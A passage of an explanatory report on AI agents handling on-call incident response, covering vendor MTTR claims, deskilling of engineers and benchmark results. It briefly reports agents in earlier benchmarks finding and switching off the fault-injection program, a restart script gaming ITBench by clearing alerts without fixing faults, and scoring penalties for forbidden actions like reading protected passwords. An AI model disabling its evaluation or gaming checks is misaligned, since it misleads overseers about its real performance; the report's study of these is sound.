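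Palcuie hopes agents could also reverse the trend by spending large amounts of computing power on simplifying systems. He bases his optimism partly on measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities. METR measures how long people take to complete a set of tasks, then finds how long a task can be before models fail more than half the time. That length has grown exponentially, and Palcuie thinks the growth is accelerating.

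An incident on New Year's Eve won Palcuie over. Requests to one of Anthropic's models began to fail, and Claude traced the errors to the code that processes images. The failing requests it examined each contained exactly 22 images, and about 200 accounts were sending them. Claude then checked when those accounts were created and found roughly 4,000 accounts with the same email template, most of which had never sent a request. It told Palcuie to stop looking at the errors because this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have filed a bug for another team and not called in the account abuse specialists.

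Agents can evidently go beyond known procedures, since no runbook would have led from a server error to a fraud ring. But they had help from a description Palcuie had already written of how a request travels through the system, and from colleagues' documentation of the company's data. He says Claude cannot take over on-call duty, and his team is still hiring. METR's threshold of 50% success is also much too low for unsupervised repairs to a live service. PagerDuty itself lets agents work alone only on well-understood incidents and keeps engineers in charge of novel or complex ones.

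The forecast still matters for staffing because an engineer can take several years to master a set of services. A company that trains engineers today has to guess what agents will be able to do by the time those engineers are fully competent.

### The vendors' figures

The best-known performance figures come from AWS, which announced in March 2026 that customers and partners testing its agent had reported "up to 75% lower MTTR" and 94% accuracy in finding the root cause. AWS did not disclose how many organisations supplied data, which incidents they counted or who decided whether a root cause was correct. The 75% figure is also the best result, not a typical one. AWS also said in the announcement that incidents were resolved three to five times faster, but five times faster would be an 80% reduction in resolution time, which exceeds the stated maximum.

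AWS also publishes results from individual customers, and they vary widely.

| Organisation | Reported result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Ads | MTTR down 33% | Nine teams, April–May 2026 |
| Applied Data Finance | MTTR down from 9.07 to 3.25 hours | Infrastructure incidents, number undisclosed |
| Western Governors University | 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours | One incident |
| CloudThat | 84% accuracy | 50 investigations |
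| Megazone Cloud | 66–72% accuracy | 28 investigations |
| Axrail | 100% accuracy, MTTR down 50% | Five incidents |
| Blazeclan | MTTR down 35% | Five investigations |
| Classmethod | 89% accuracy | A projection |

The Amazon Ads result is the most informative because nine teams used the agent in production, although Amazon was assessing its own product. Investigation time fell by 58%, but MTTR fell by only 33%, presumably because diagnosis is only part of resolving an incident. The number of incidents stayed the same, so there is no sign yet of the prevention Palcuie hopes for, though two months may be too short to see it.

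Results from five incidents are very weak evidence of an agent's accuracy. An agent that is right 70% of the time would get all five right about once in six attempts. Some customers also report investigation time as if it were MTTR. NCS Australia, for example, claims a 73% reduction in MTTR, but its supporting figure is a fall in average investigation time from 25 minutes to five, which is an 80% reduction. The last five companies in the table manage cloud systems for other businesses and are AWS partners, so they have a commercial interest in the product.

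Other vendors' figures have different problems. Traversal says MTTR typically improves by more than 80% but publishes no supporting data. New Relic's *Data Report Reveals Clear Link Between AIOps Usage and Increased Engineer Productivity* (2026) draws on data from 6.6 million users of its monitoring platform and finds that those with its AI features closed issues about 25% faster. But customers who pay for these features may already have better-run teams. The features also include older methods such as alert grouping, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of language models.

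### Why a lower MTTR can hide longer outages

Even an accurate MTTR figure can be misleading. Suppose a team has ten incidents a month. Nine are routine and take 40 minutes each, and one is novel and takes four hours, so MTTR is 60 minutes. The team then adopts an agent that resolves each routine incident in ten minutes, but its engineers are out of practice and the novel outage now takes six hours. MTTR falls to 45 minutes even though the novel outage lasts two hours longer.

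| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nine routine incidents | 40 minutes each | 10 minutes each |
| One novel outage | 240 minutes | 360 minutes |
| Total | 600 minutes | 450 minutes |
| MTTR | 60 minutes | 45 minutes |

In this invented example, MTTR has fallen by 25% while the worst outage has become 50% longer. The novel outage could last up to eight and a half hours without raising MTTR above its old level. A supporter of agents could fairly reply that total downtime has fallen too.

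Customers may still feel that the service has become worse, because they are more likely to run into a long outage than a short one. Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, explains this effect in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient* (2026). Measuring what customers experience requires weighting each incident by its length. In the example above, the outage a customer runs into lasted two hours in total, on average, before the change and lasts almost five after it. Brooker gives a case in which MTTR is just over an hour but the weighted average is about six hours.

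MTTR is also too noisy to show reliably whether a new tool has worked. It came from manufacturing, where parts wear out fairly predictably, as Dark Reading explains. Most software incidents are short, but a few very long ones dominate the average. In the Google report *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič simulated the effect of a real improvement using incident data from three companies. MTTR still got worse in 38%, 40% and 20% of the simulations, according to Blameless. A very large improvement would be easier to detect, but five incidents would still be too few.

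The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a collection of public incident reports, points to the same problem. Its 2021 report covered 1,803 incident reports from 598 organisations and, according to ITOps Times, rejected the mean as a summary of incident durations because they are so uneven. The 2022 edition examined nearly 10,000 incidents, found no correlation between an incident's length and its severity, and called for companies to stop using MTTR. Companies chose to make these incidents public, so the sample may not be typical, but the objection to averaging holds for any similarly uneven data.

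*The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (Nash, 2022) recommends tracking customer feedback, near misses, and how many people and teams each incident involves. But MTTR remains popular. At SREcon Americas 2026, a conference for reliability engineers, Colette Alexander of the Resilience in Software Foundation told Google's podcast that she was "really upset" to hear MTTR promoted in a keynote.

Companies will learn even less about their engineers from MTTR if agents take over the familiar failures. Surfing Complexity's *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025) considers a team whose remaining failures are all novel. The engineers have to improvise every time, and their speed depends on how well prepared they are for failures nobody foresaw.

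## The case that approving fixes erodes the skill to make them

Engineers who face a novel outage draw on what they learned from earlier incidents, and critics of delegation argue that agents will deprive engineers of this experience. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) made the same argument about process industries, such as chemical manufacturing, with some examples from aircraft.

### Bainbridge's argument

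Designers often automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, but they still leave the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". In practice the operator has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automatic controller requires skills that the operator has stopped using. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. After a long time watching the controller, the experienced operator may perform like a novice. The operator also takes over when something has already gone wrong, and so needs more skill than usual.

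Bainbridge thought the ability to diagnose faults would fade too. Operators need to know how the process behaves to devise a new response to an unusual fault. They build this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and they recall it quickly only if they use it often. They also need to know what the process is currently doing, so operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act on much less information.

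Even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Bainbridge saw a more serious problem in asking operators to check a computer that makes decisions faster and from more data than they can. Operators can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable, and she called their job "an impossible task".

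Some of this applies poorly to on-call engineers. They don't control a service by hand from minute to minute, and they get alerts, so they don't have to watch dashboards. The points about diagnosis and about judging a computer's decisions apply much better. Bainbridge also considered computers that advise an operator, which is close to how an approval gate works. She wrote that operators who follow advice react more slowly than those who work out the steps themselves, and get "no practice in being 'intelligent'". However, her paper is a five-page review, and to support the claim that unused knowledge fades, she asks readers to think of a school subject they have ignored since the exam.

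### From fewer incidents to a poorer picture of the system

For on-call work, the argument depends on several effects. The most obvious is that engineers handle fewer routine incidents. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents in a large cloud provider's network that resolve over 90% of well-understood failures without a person. Rare and novel failures still go to engineers. Suppose eight engineers share ten incidents a month, or about 15 each per year. If agents resolve nine in ten, each engineer handles only one or two a year, and these will tend to be the hardest.

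Even PagerDuty accepts this point. *AI Coded It, AI Shipped It, Who Owns It?* (Bird, 2026), on the company's engineering blog, says responders will lose the "easy" repetitions that teach them to resolve incidents and keep them familiar with the system. But the loss depends on how many incidents remain for engineers to handle. Bainbridge noted that operators who handle frequent alarms get plenty of practice in their normal work. If AI-written code causes many more failures, as Google expects, engineers may stay busy even if agents handle most of them.

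An approval gate has a subtler effect, because the engineer still hears about every incident but works out less of each one. Palcuie asked his audience what they would have learned if Claude had found the error and suggested a rollback, and they had approved it and it had worked. He said he had not resolved this for himself.

The engineer has probably learned that a rollback fixes this symptom, and perhaps which component broke. But the agent thought up the other explanations and ruled them out. A successful rollback also gives the engineer little feedback, because it can clear the errors even if everyone has misunderstood the cause. An engineer who studies the evidence and forms a view before approving could learn much more, as trainees do when they shadow a colleague's shifts. How much skill engineers lose therefore depends partly on how carefully they review fixes before approving them.

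Engineers' knowledge of a system can also go out of date between incidents. Great Circle, an incident management consultancy, gives the example of an engineer who knew a deployment pipeline well from building, tuning and fixing it. AI tools then took over most of that work. When something breaks six months later that the tools cannot fix, the engineer's knowledge may be six months old. Keeping agents out of incident response would not prevent this, because the knowledge goes out of date before the incident begins.

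In *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, Reed, who coordinates incident response at the financial company Chime, describes a team that was running two versions of a service, one written in Java and the other in Go. The Go version had left some data untagged, so the team asked an AI tool to translate the relevant Java code into Go. The team knew little Go, and the person who had written the service had left long before. They found the new code hard to review but deployed it anyway, and it caused a second incident. Reed thinks this made the incident two to three times longer but acknowledges that he cannot prove it. AI had not caused the team's ignorance of Go, but their review gave little protection because they could not judge the change.

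### Joining late, and losing the reason to fix causes

An engineer who takes over from an agent joins an investigation that the agent could not complete. Google's AI Operator, which responds first to alerts, passes an incident to a person if it cannot find the root cause or the case falls outside its safe limits. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say it also posts its full investigation so that the engineer need not start from scratch. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response*, however, reports a concern that people who arrive after the initial investigation lack the context they would have gained by doing it. Reed adds that they have to work out what the automation has already tried as well as what is wrong. An attempted repair may have changed the symptoms.

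An AI-generated hypothesis about the cause of an incident does seem to help on average. Google compared incidents with and without one, and found that it cut the average time to mitigation by 10%. But this average, like MTTR, could hide a few much longer incidents in which the hypothesis was wrong.

Finally, agents may weaken the incentive to remove the causes of incidents. Engineers on a small rotation fix a recurring fault partly because they don't want it to wake them again. Palcuie worries that engineers no longer feel the pain of a recurring fault if an agent deals with the alert.

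Google saw a similar problem with an earlier kind of delegation. *The Evolution of Automation at Google*, a chapter of the company's 2016 book, describes how teams handed the work of setting up their services in new clusters, or groups of servers, to one dedicated team. The service teams then had little reason to make setup easy. The systems changed more than a thousand times a day and the setup scripts fell out of date, but it was a while before this slowed the work. Google eventually made the service teams responsible for setup again.

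In that case, the work was setup rather than repair, and people rather than agents had taken it over, but the incentive was much the same. This problem is probably the easiest of these to solve. Agents record every incident they handle, so a manager can count the repeats and insist that someone fix the cause.

### Seniors who forget and juniors who never learn

Senior and junior engineers face different risks. In *AI Isn't Replacing SREs. It's Deskilling Them*, a newsletter from the monitoring company SigNoz, Elizabeth distinguishes deskilling, which is losing an ability, from never-skilling, which is never developing it.

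Deskilling affects experienced engineers, who may stop reading raw logs because an agent summarises them, and stop forming hypotheses because it suggests a cause. Each change saves time, and Elizabeth thinks engineers don't notice their skills declining because their visible output stays high. They still remember past outages, though, and could presumably recover their skills faster than a beginner could learn them.

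Never-skilling affects people who join after agents are already in use. Palcuie expects junior and mid-level engineers to miss out on the easier incidents, where they would have had to produce a rollback command under pressure. They may then misjudge how to respond to a serious failure that the model can't handle. In the past, newcomers who had played a small part in an incident sometimes had to write its postmortem to learn how the system's parts worked together. Palcuie hated this chore and now has Claude write the first draft. Google's new hires also used to learn how services worked inside by setting them up in new clusters.

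*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the same point about agents in general. Users may never develop the basic skills of a task they delegate, yet they need those skills to take over when automation fails. Researchers have measured skill loss in other professions, such as medicine, but not yet in on-call engineers.

Never-skilling could also stay hidden for years. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. A cloud company may now be in the same position. Its senior engineers learned the work before agents arrived, so they can judge proposed fixes and still solve novel outages. Good results today are therefore weak evidence of how the company will manage after those engineers leave.

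### A forecast of longer complex incidents

In *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, Kalache (September 2026) predicts that MTTR will fall for most incidents as agents help to resolve them, but that resolution times "will shoot up for complex incidents" because responders will have lost touch with their systems. Kalache offers no incident data to support this forecast.

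Kalache was an SRE at LinkedIn and designed a prototype of a self-repairing system there in 2012. But Kalache now works for Rootly, which sells incident-management tools and has partnered with Uptime Labs, a company that sells incident simulations. The same article recommends simulations as a remedy.

Several of the other warnings come from connected sources. InfoQ's article covers a discussion promoted by Uptime Labs, with contributions from Rootly and Chime, and draws on Reed's talk. Great Circle, which sells consulting, names Uptime Labs as building suitable training tools. Nearly all of these warnings cite Bainbridge. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently. Palcuie's concern carries more weight because his employer sells the model that does the work.

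Complex incidents could also get longer on average without any loss of skill. Suppose a team has four complex outages, lasting two, three, four and seven hours, an average of four. If a better agent resolves the two shortest in minutes, the outages left to the engineers average five and a half hours, although nobody has become slower. To test Kalache's prediction fairly, a company would have to compare outages of similar difficulty before and after it adopted agents. It could also give engineers the same staged fault at intervals, with the agent turned off.

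### The comparison with earlier automation

Engineers have given up hands-on practice before, and their services became more reliable. Engineers for Google's advertising products once switched databases to a backup by hand, a procedure called failover that took 30 to 90 minutes. When Google wanted to move these databases to a system that could restart them once or twice a week, each failover had to cause less than 30 seconds of downtime, which no manual procedure could achieve. In 2009 the team completed a program that met this limit 95% of the time. Time spent on mundane operations fell by 95%, and the engineers used the time saved to automate other tedious work and improve the infrastructure.

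Going back to manual failover to keep engineers in practice would make little sense. Autoscaling, which adds servers as demand rises, and managed databases, which a cloud provider runs for its customers, have also taken practice away from engineers. Reed mentions an older example, the compiler, which translates a program into instructions for the processor that few programmers now write themselves.

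Google's leaders apply the same reasoning to agents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want SREs to set the limits within which agents act and to check the data used to evaluate them. When an interviewer on Google's podcast asked how engineers would keep their intuition, Matt Zelesko, the company's head of SRE, said they still needed to know the production systems. But he said this knowledge might be "abstracted up a few levels", which he thought was fine because engineers could then oversee more systems. He said that after Google's teams adopted common tools, an SRE who supported YouTube could also support Workspace, Google's office software. In terms of Murphy's question, Zelesko is treating much of the old skill as long division.

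Critics can reply that earlier tools automated procedures engineers already understood. Google's chapter calls this work "the execution of well-scoped, known procedures", and adds that people who build automation come to understand the process deeply. Automating failover also left engineers the harder work of finding out why things broke. Agents take over that diagnosis, and Great Circle argues that they are doing so within months, whereas earlier automation spread over years.

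The higher-level work that Google proposes also depends on diagnosis. Someone who checks evaluation data has to know which mitigation was right. Malik's system writes its playbooks partly by observing how engineers resolve incidents, so it needs engineers who can still resolve them. Murphy also says in the slides that deskilling has huge implications for training data as well as for staff.

However, procedures and diagnosis are harder to separate than the critics' argument requires. Google's early tools already detected broken machines, moved services off them, sent them for repair and restored their configuration. Much of agents' work is also routine. Malik's figure of over 90% covers failures that the company already understood, and using an agent for those may be little different from automating failover.

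Earlier automation could also fail in ways that engineers were out of practice at handling. Great Circle describes an autoscaler that starts so many servers at once that they overwhelm the database, time out and restart in a loop. The engineers who respond need to understand scaling behaviour they have not had to think about for years. According to QCon San Francisco (2024), a software conference, Courtney Nash's research on public incident reports showed how important people are in understanding and recovering from automation failures. Yet companies kept the automation, and Great Circle itself says the benefits have usually outweighed the drawbacks. A supporter of agents could therefore accept most of Bainbridge's argument and still expect less downtime overall.

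Bainbridge also cited a study that favours automation. Pilots using autopilot reported planning less in abnormal conditions outside the aircraft but more in emergencies with the aircraft itself, apparently because the autopilot freed them to think. An agent that cannot explain a novel outage may still search logs and compare releases while an engineer considers the cause. The engineer would then have to lead the investigation, but not do all of it by hand.

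Google's chapter on automation acknowledges the loss of practice and says it causes more trouble when a system is only partly automated. The organisation assumes that people can always fall back on the manual procedure, but that procedure may stop working over time. This makes it risky to keep relying on human approval for long. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe approval as a short stage for building trust, or a fallback when a safety check fails. But AI Operator still requires it for critical operations and acts alone only in minor incidents. The engineers working with it could therefore lose practice on minor incidents while remaining responsible for serious ones.

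Whether engineers can safely forget a skill depends on how often they will need it again. Programmers could forget processor instructions because compilers almost never fail in a way that requires them. Incident agents do fail, and Google still relies on people when that happens. The comparison with earlier automation applies well to fluency with commands, since an engineer who knows that a location needs draining can look up the command or have the agent run it. It applies much less well to knowledge of service dependencies and past failures, which engineers need to decide what to do when the agent has no answer.

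## How well agents diagnose and repair failures

Engineers will still have to make some repairs themselves, and how many depends on how well agents perform. Vendors' accuracy figures are a poor guide to this, so researchers have built benchmarks in which they deliberately break a test system and score an agent's attempts to find and repair the fault. On these tests, the better agents repair most faults of a common kind. They do much worse when the fault is in the hardware or when two conditions together cause the failure. They also often give the right answer without checking it.

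### How a benchmark breaks a system and judges the repair

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents 90 problems that an agent must solve on a running system. Each uses a small online service, such as a hotel-booking site or a social network. The service runs on Kubernetes, software that many companies use to manage programs across a group of servers, and simulated users send it requests throughout.

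A program then introduces a defect. In one of the simpler problems, it gives part of the social network the wrong network port, so users' requests fail. Other problems involve a bug in the code, an overload or a damaged disk. The program can also add noise, meaning brief disturbances that clear up by themselves, such as a process that crashes and restarts.

The agent can query metrics, logs and traces and run commands that change the system. It first submits a written diagnosis, then works on a repair and reports when it has finished. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grades the diagnosis by comparing it with the known cause and answering nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault began, what kind it was and how far its effects reached. A diagnosis needs at least seven yes answers to pass. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, this grader agreed with a human expert 95% of the time.

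In SREGym, a program checks that the defect is gone and the service is healthy, for example that users' requests succeed again, rather than only checking that the alert has cleared. Clark and colleagues point out that in ITBench, an earlier benchmark, a script that just kept restarting components could pass 8 of the 18 repair problems, because the restarts cleared the alert but left the defect in place. Agents in earlier benchmarks could also find the fault-injection program and switch it off, so SREGym hides it.

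### Results on common and less common faults

Clark and colleagues tested Stratus, the research agent that undoes its failed repairs, and two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Across all combinations of agent, model and noise, the agents correctly diagnosed 38.1% to 72.6% of the faults and repaired 40.4% to 78.5%. The table gives the results without noise. Its last column covers 13 problems of kinds that earlier benchmarks did not include.

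| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both in one run | Both, on the 13 new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 28.2% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 17.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 15.4% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 10.3% |

Acting alone, Claude Code would have left about a quarter of these faults unrepaired. With the two stronger models, repairs took an average of 6 to 13 minutes, counting runs that timed out as 30 minutes. At the slower end, one repair would use almost all the downtime that a 99.99% availability target allows in three months.

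The drop on the new kinds of problem is large, but its size is uncertain because there are so few of these problems. Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired the fault in 11 of 39 runs without noise and in 19 of 39 with it. The noise is unlikely to have helped, so the difference is probably due to chance. The other agents' scores also fell sharply on these problems, so the drop itself is probably real.

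One of the new problems simulates a disk that intermittently fails to read its data, which makes the databases on that machine crash with an input/output error. The three agents each attempted the problem three times without noise, and none identified the disk as the cause. They blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic or the application's failure to handle the error. None suggested examining the disk, though Clark and colleagues call that a standard response for an SRE.

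Another group of problems involves metastable failures, in which a system stays overloaded after the initial cause is gone. In SREGym's example, parts of the hotel-booking service wait only 50 milliseconds for an answer from one another, then retry up to 30 times. The service is already busy with 3,000 requests per second when a short burst of other work slows its processors. Answers now take longer than 50 milliseconds, so each second's requests can generate up to 90,000 retries. These retries take up the servers' capacity, causing new requests to time out and generate more retries, so the overload continues after the burst ends.

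The benchmark pairs a bad setting, such as this retry rule, with a limit on processing power or memory that produces no error messages. A complete diagnosis has to name both and explain how they interact, and no agent did this in any run. The agents usually found the bad setting, which is visible in traces and configuration files. Codex once found the resource limit but dismissed the bad setting as a side effect. In some runs the agent restored the service anyway by correcting the setting and restarting the affected parts, which cleared the retries. That would have satisfied users but left the limit in place for the next busy period.

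These scores probably understate what the best agents can do by late 2026. The test used a March version of GPT-5.4, and companies have released stronger models since. Companies also now use SREGym to evaluate commercial products, and the October 2026 releases of Devin Oncall and Datadog's Scout 1.0 both included SREGym results.

### Right answers without enough evidence

Agents can repair a fault that they have misdiagnosed. In SREGym, they repaired the fault in 22% to 62% of the runs in which their diagnosis had failed, depending on the agent and model. A wrong or incomplete diagnosis preceded about one in five of Claude Code's successful repairs and about three in ten of Stratus's with the same model.

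Clark and colleagues give two explanations for how an agent can repair a failure it has misdiagnosed. Sometimes the agent recognises a symptom and applies a standard remedy that happens to work. At other times it detects that the failure has persisted, forms a new hypothesis and tries again. Stratus made an average of 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. On a live service, each failed attempt is another change that an engineer may have to approve and undo. An engineer who accepts a lucky fix may also remember the wrong diagnosis, because the errors stopped after the agent gave it.

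In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the evidence behind correct diagnoses. They created 754 failures in two test applications and saved what the diagnostic tools would return for each one, so every agent could investigate the same unchanging incident and choose its own queries. They also listed the facts an investigator would need to establish for each incident, allowing for different routes to the same conclusion.

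In one incident, a shipping service could not find its own servers because it was searching for the label "shipping_service", but the servers were labeled "shippingservice". An agent saw that the service had no servers attached and noted the label it was searching for. The agent correctly reported a mismatch but never checked the servers' label.

GPT-5 identified both the faulty component and the type of fault in 68% of cases on each application. But nearly half of these correct answers lacked sufficient evidence (33.1% of all cases on one application and 29.4% on the other). To see whether their list of required facts was too strict, Wang and colleagues manually checked 100 runs in which one of three models gave a correct answer without sufficient evidence. In only 5 had the agent established the cause by another valid route. In 73 it had stopped at a revealing log message or event without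 tracing it to its source, and in 22 it had guessed between explanations that the evidence left open.

Experienced engineers also go straight from a familiar symptom to its likely cause, which often saves time. A well-informed guess may be good enough when the fix is easy to reverse. Guessing is much riskier when a new kind of failure produces the same log message as an old one, because the agent will not have collected the evidence needed to tell them apart.

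Slowdowns were the hardest failures to diagnose in the larger application, a ticket-booking system with 41 services. GPT-5 correctly diagnosed almost nine out of ten of the easier cases there but none of the slowdowns. Six of the eleven models scored zero on slowdowns, and the best, Qwen3.5-Plus, reached 29%. All the services can look healthy during a slowdown, and the delay spreads from one to the next, so the slowest service may not be the one at fault. Most of the models in this test, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were well behind the best available by the end of 2026.

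The software around a model affects how thoroughly it investigates. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in a simple loop of queries and then inside Codex, with the same diagnostic tools. On the ticket-booking system, the share of cases with complete evidence rose from 38% to 81%, and accuracy rose from 55% to 67%. Codex also processed about 60% more text per case. Operators can therefore correct some of this weakness without a better model.

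Benchmarks with staged faults don't show how well models would do on real outages. Tran and colleagues collected 950 incident reports published by Microsoft, Google, GitHub and Atlassian, and removed sentences that revealed the cause. The models received a short summary of each incident and had no tools. Human graders then checked 375 predicted causes and 375 predicted mitigations from GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a smaller model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They accepted about 26% of each, but only seven of the predicted causes precisely matched the real one.

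These are old models, and an engineer given only a short summary would probably do badly too, so the result mainly confirms that an agent needs access to the system. Many of the wrong answers restated the symptom as if it were a cause. In one Google incident, customers could not attach files to support requests because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. The model attributed this to a failure in the file-upload function, probably in a "backend service, API, or database". An approver in a hurry might accept this explanation, although it adds almost nothing to the original complaint.

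### Sixty faults in an hour

In most benchmarks, an agent gets one incident at a time and is told that something is wrong. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the agent in charge of a service while about sixty faults arrive over an hour, and then for another half hour with no new faults. Many of the faults come from plausible changes to code or settings that passed the usual checks. The agent gets a turn every two minutes, when it reads the alerts so far and decides for itself which belong together.

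The score follows each fault through three stages. The agent correlates a fault if it groups at least one of the fault's alerts into a matching incident. It locates the fault if it names the right service and the specific thing that went wrong there, and it repairs the fault if its action restores the service while the fault is still active. For each fault, *a*, *b* and *c* are 1 if the agent completed the corresponding stage and 0 if it did not. If *N* is the number of faults and *d* is 1 when the agent attempted a forbidden action, such as reading protected passwords, the formula is:

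Score = 100 × (1 − *d*/2) × (1/*N*) × the sum over all faults of (*a* + *ab* + *abc*)/3

Because the score uses products, a later stage counts only if the agent completed the earlier ones. Suppose an agent correlates 40 of 60 faults, locates 25 of those 40 and repairs 2 of those 25. It earns 40 + 25 + 2 = 67 points out of a possible 180, so with no forbidden action its score is 37.2. A forbidden action would halve this to 18.6. The two repairs add only about 1.1 to the score of 37.2, and an agent that correlated and located every fault but repaired none would still score 66.7.

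Tian and colleagues compared ten methods using two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and noted that neither is the most capable available. The best score was 41.3, from a method that groups alerts by fixed rules and prompts Kimi K2.5 once per turn for a diagnosis and repair plan. A script with no language model came second with 33.5. It looks up each type of alert in a table and then rolls back a release, restarts a component or adds capacity. The script repaired 2.4% of the faults in time, and no method repaired more.

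Tian and colleagues designed the fault schedule as a stress test, and its conditions are much harsher than normal operation. About six faults are active at once, and each disappears after four to twelve minutes, whether or not the agent has dealt with it. Successful repairs took a median of 7 to 13 minutes, depending on the method, so many faults disappeared before a repair at that speed could finish.

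They also ran one of the simpler agents, again with Kimi K2.5, on faults that stayed open until the end of the run. It repaired half of them when there were five and 18% when there were ten, compared with 0.6% in the full marathon. Other conditions differed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of workload. But it suggests that the time limit and the number of simultaneous faults are much of the reason the repair rate was near zero.

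The agents also chose poor remedies. In the marathon, 44 of that simpler agent's 46 actions targeted a service that was faulty at the time but did not repair it. In another run, a service had failed because its configuration named a faulty version of its software, and the remedy was to roll the service back. Claude Code identified the right service but made two useless configuration changes and proposed a patch that the safety rules blocked. When it tried the rollback, the fault had two minutes left, too little time for the repair to take effect. The top-scoring method dealt with the same type of fault in another application by rolling back the service about three minutes after it broke.

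Tian and colleagues also measured how many user requests failed or ran slowly, compared with a run that had no agent. The results ranged from 23% fewer to 51% more. Much of this variation is probably chance, since a method called OpsMem had 24% more of these requests than the run with no agent, in runs where it carried out only five actions in total. The results are therefore weak evidence of either harm or benefit.

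### Correlation mistaken for cause

At Anthropic, Claude tends to mistake cache failures for a shortage of servers, and agents make very similar mistakes in the benchmarks. In SREGym, they tended to settle on the first plausible abnormality they found. Noise made this worse and lowered every agent's diagnosis rate, by about ten percentage points for the stronger models.

In one SREGym problem, someone has changed a database password, so a program that needs the database keeps crashing. Agents often blamed a shortage of memory because the program's memory limit was low. Yet they had also seen that the program could reach the database but not log in, which fits a wrong password much better. One agent mentioned the password command several times and still blamed memory.

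In another problem, a setting made every program in the system clear its memory too often, which slowed the whole service. An agent noticed a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two components and inferred that a network rule was adding 150 milliseconds in each direction. No such rule existed, so the agent's proposed repair could not work.

In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in 5,000 investigations, in which ten combinations of agent and model each worked on the same 500 failures. The researchers mapped how each fault had spread from service to service until users noticed it. The best combination, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, named the right service in 90% of cases. The same agent with Qwen3.5-Plus did so in 79%.

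Even when agents named the right service, they reconstructed only part of the route the fault had taken. Lu and colleagues scored each reconstruction from 0 to 1, deducting for missing and invented links, and no combination averaged above 0.67. Engineers need to know the route to judge which other services may be at risk and whether a proposed fix will reach the source.

Lu and colleagues then examined by hand 154 failed investigations by the agent with the best result. In 54% of the failures with Sonnet and 68% with Qwen, the agent claimed that one service had affected another without testing the connection between them. In 42% and 33%, it relied on the most prominent signal, and so tended to blame a service affected by the fault instead of the one that had caused it, where the signs were weaker. In 30% and 44%, it took an absence of reported errors as a sign that a service was healthy,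 although a service that has stopped working may also stop reporting errors. An investigation could contain several of these mistakes.

In the New Year's Eve incident, Claude did not settle for the first plausible explanation and traced errors in image processing to a fraud ring. It could test each step by counting requests or accounts in data it had access to. In the cache incidents, the same graph fitted two explanations, and choosing between them required knowing how the service behaves without its cache. Palcuie's two cases are anecdotes, but they fit the benchmark results. Agents seem strongest when the answer is somewhere in a large amount of data, and weaker when the data fit several causes and telling them apart requires knowledge of the particular system.

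Simple countermeasures can reduce some of these errors. Lu and colleagues built a prototype that grounds an agent's reasoning in the evidence and checks its conclusions, and accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points on two other benchmarks. Showing agents past cases helps less reliably. When Wang and colleagues gave three models examples of successful investigations with similar symptoms, average accuracy rose from 70% to 79% on the smaller application but fell from 58% to 56% on the larger one. They suggest that an example with the same symptoms may have had a different cause. A file of past lessons could mislead an agent in the same way when a new outage resembles an old one.

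### Whether any test measures novelty

SREGym's new kinds of problem come closest to testing agents on novel outages, but they are new mainly to benchmarks. Clark and colleagues cite research from 2021 on metastable failures and from 2007 on disk errors, so the models' training data may well have covered both. The test applications are also public, and Tian and colleagues acknowledge that models may have memorised parts of them.

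An outage that is new to one organisation may be familiar to others, and an agent trained on their published experience could handle it better than an engineer who has worked on only one system. A benchmark can hardly test agents on a failure that nobody has described, because its designers must know the cause to inject the fault and grade the answer.

Results from older diagnosis tools suggest that success on familiar systems may not carry over to new ones. In *Beyond Microservices*, Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested 24 conventional diagnosis methods, none of them a language-model agent, on servers that run language models. The methods came from research on ordinary web services, and Scheinert and colleagues concluded that they do not generalise to this newer kind of system. Language-model agents can read documentation and choose their own queries, so they may adapt better,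 but this still needs testing on systems with little public documentation.

The benchmarks also use small systems. SREGym's largest application has 40 services, while companies such as Netflix and Uber run thousands. A larger system gives an agent more places to search and more unrelated faults to confuse with the real one. The published scores are too low for current agents because the tests used older models, but agents would probably do worse on a large company's systems than on these small ones.

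These tests compare agents only with one another, so they do not show how an on-call engineer would have done on the same faults. Clark and colleagues write that a human SRE could pursue several hypotheses at once until the real cause emerged, but they did not test engineers on their 90 problems. An operator could make this comparison by saving the telemetry from a real outage, as Wang and colleagues did with staged outages, and giving it to engineers and agents who had never seen the incident. The operator could then measure how often each found the cause, and how often engineers working with an agent noticed when its explanation was wrong.

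## What recent large outages required of engineers

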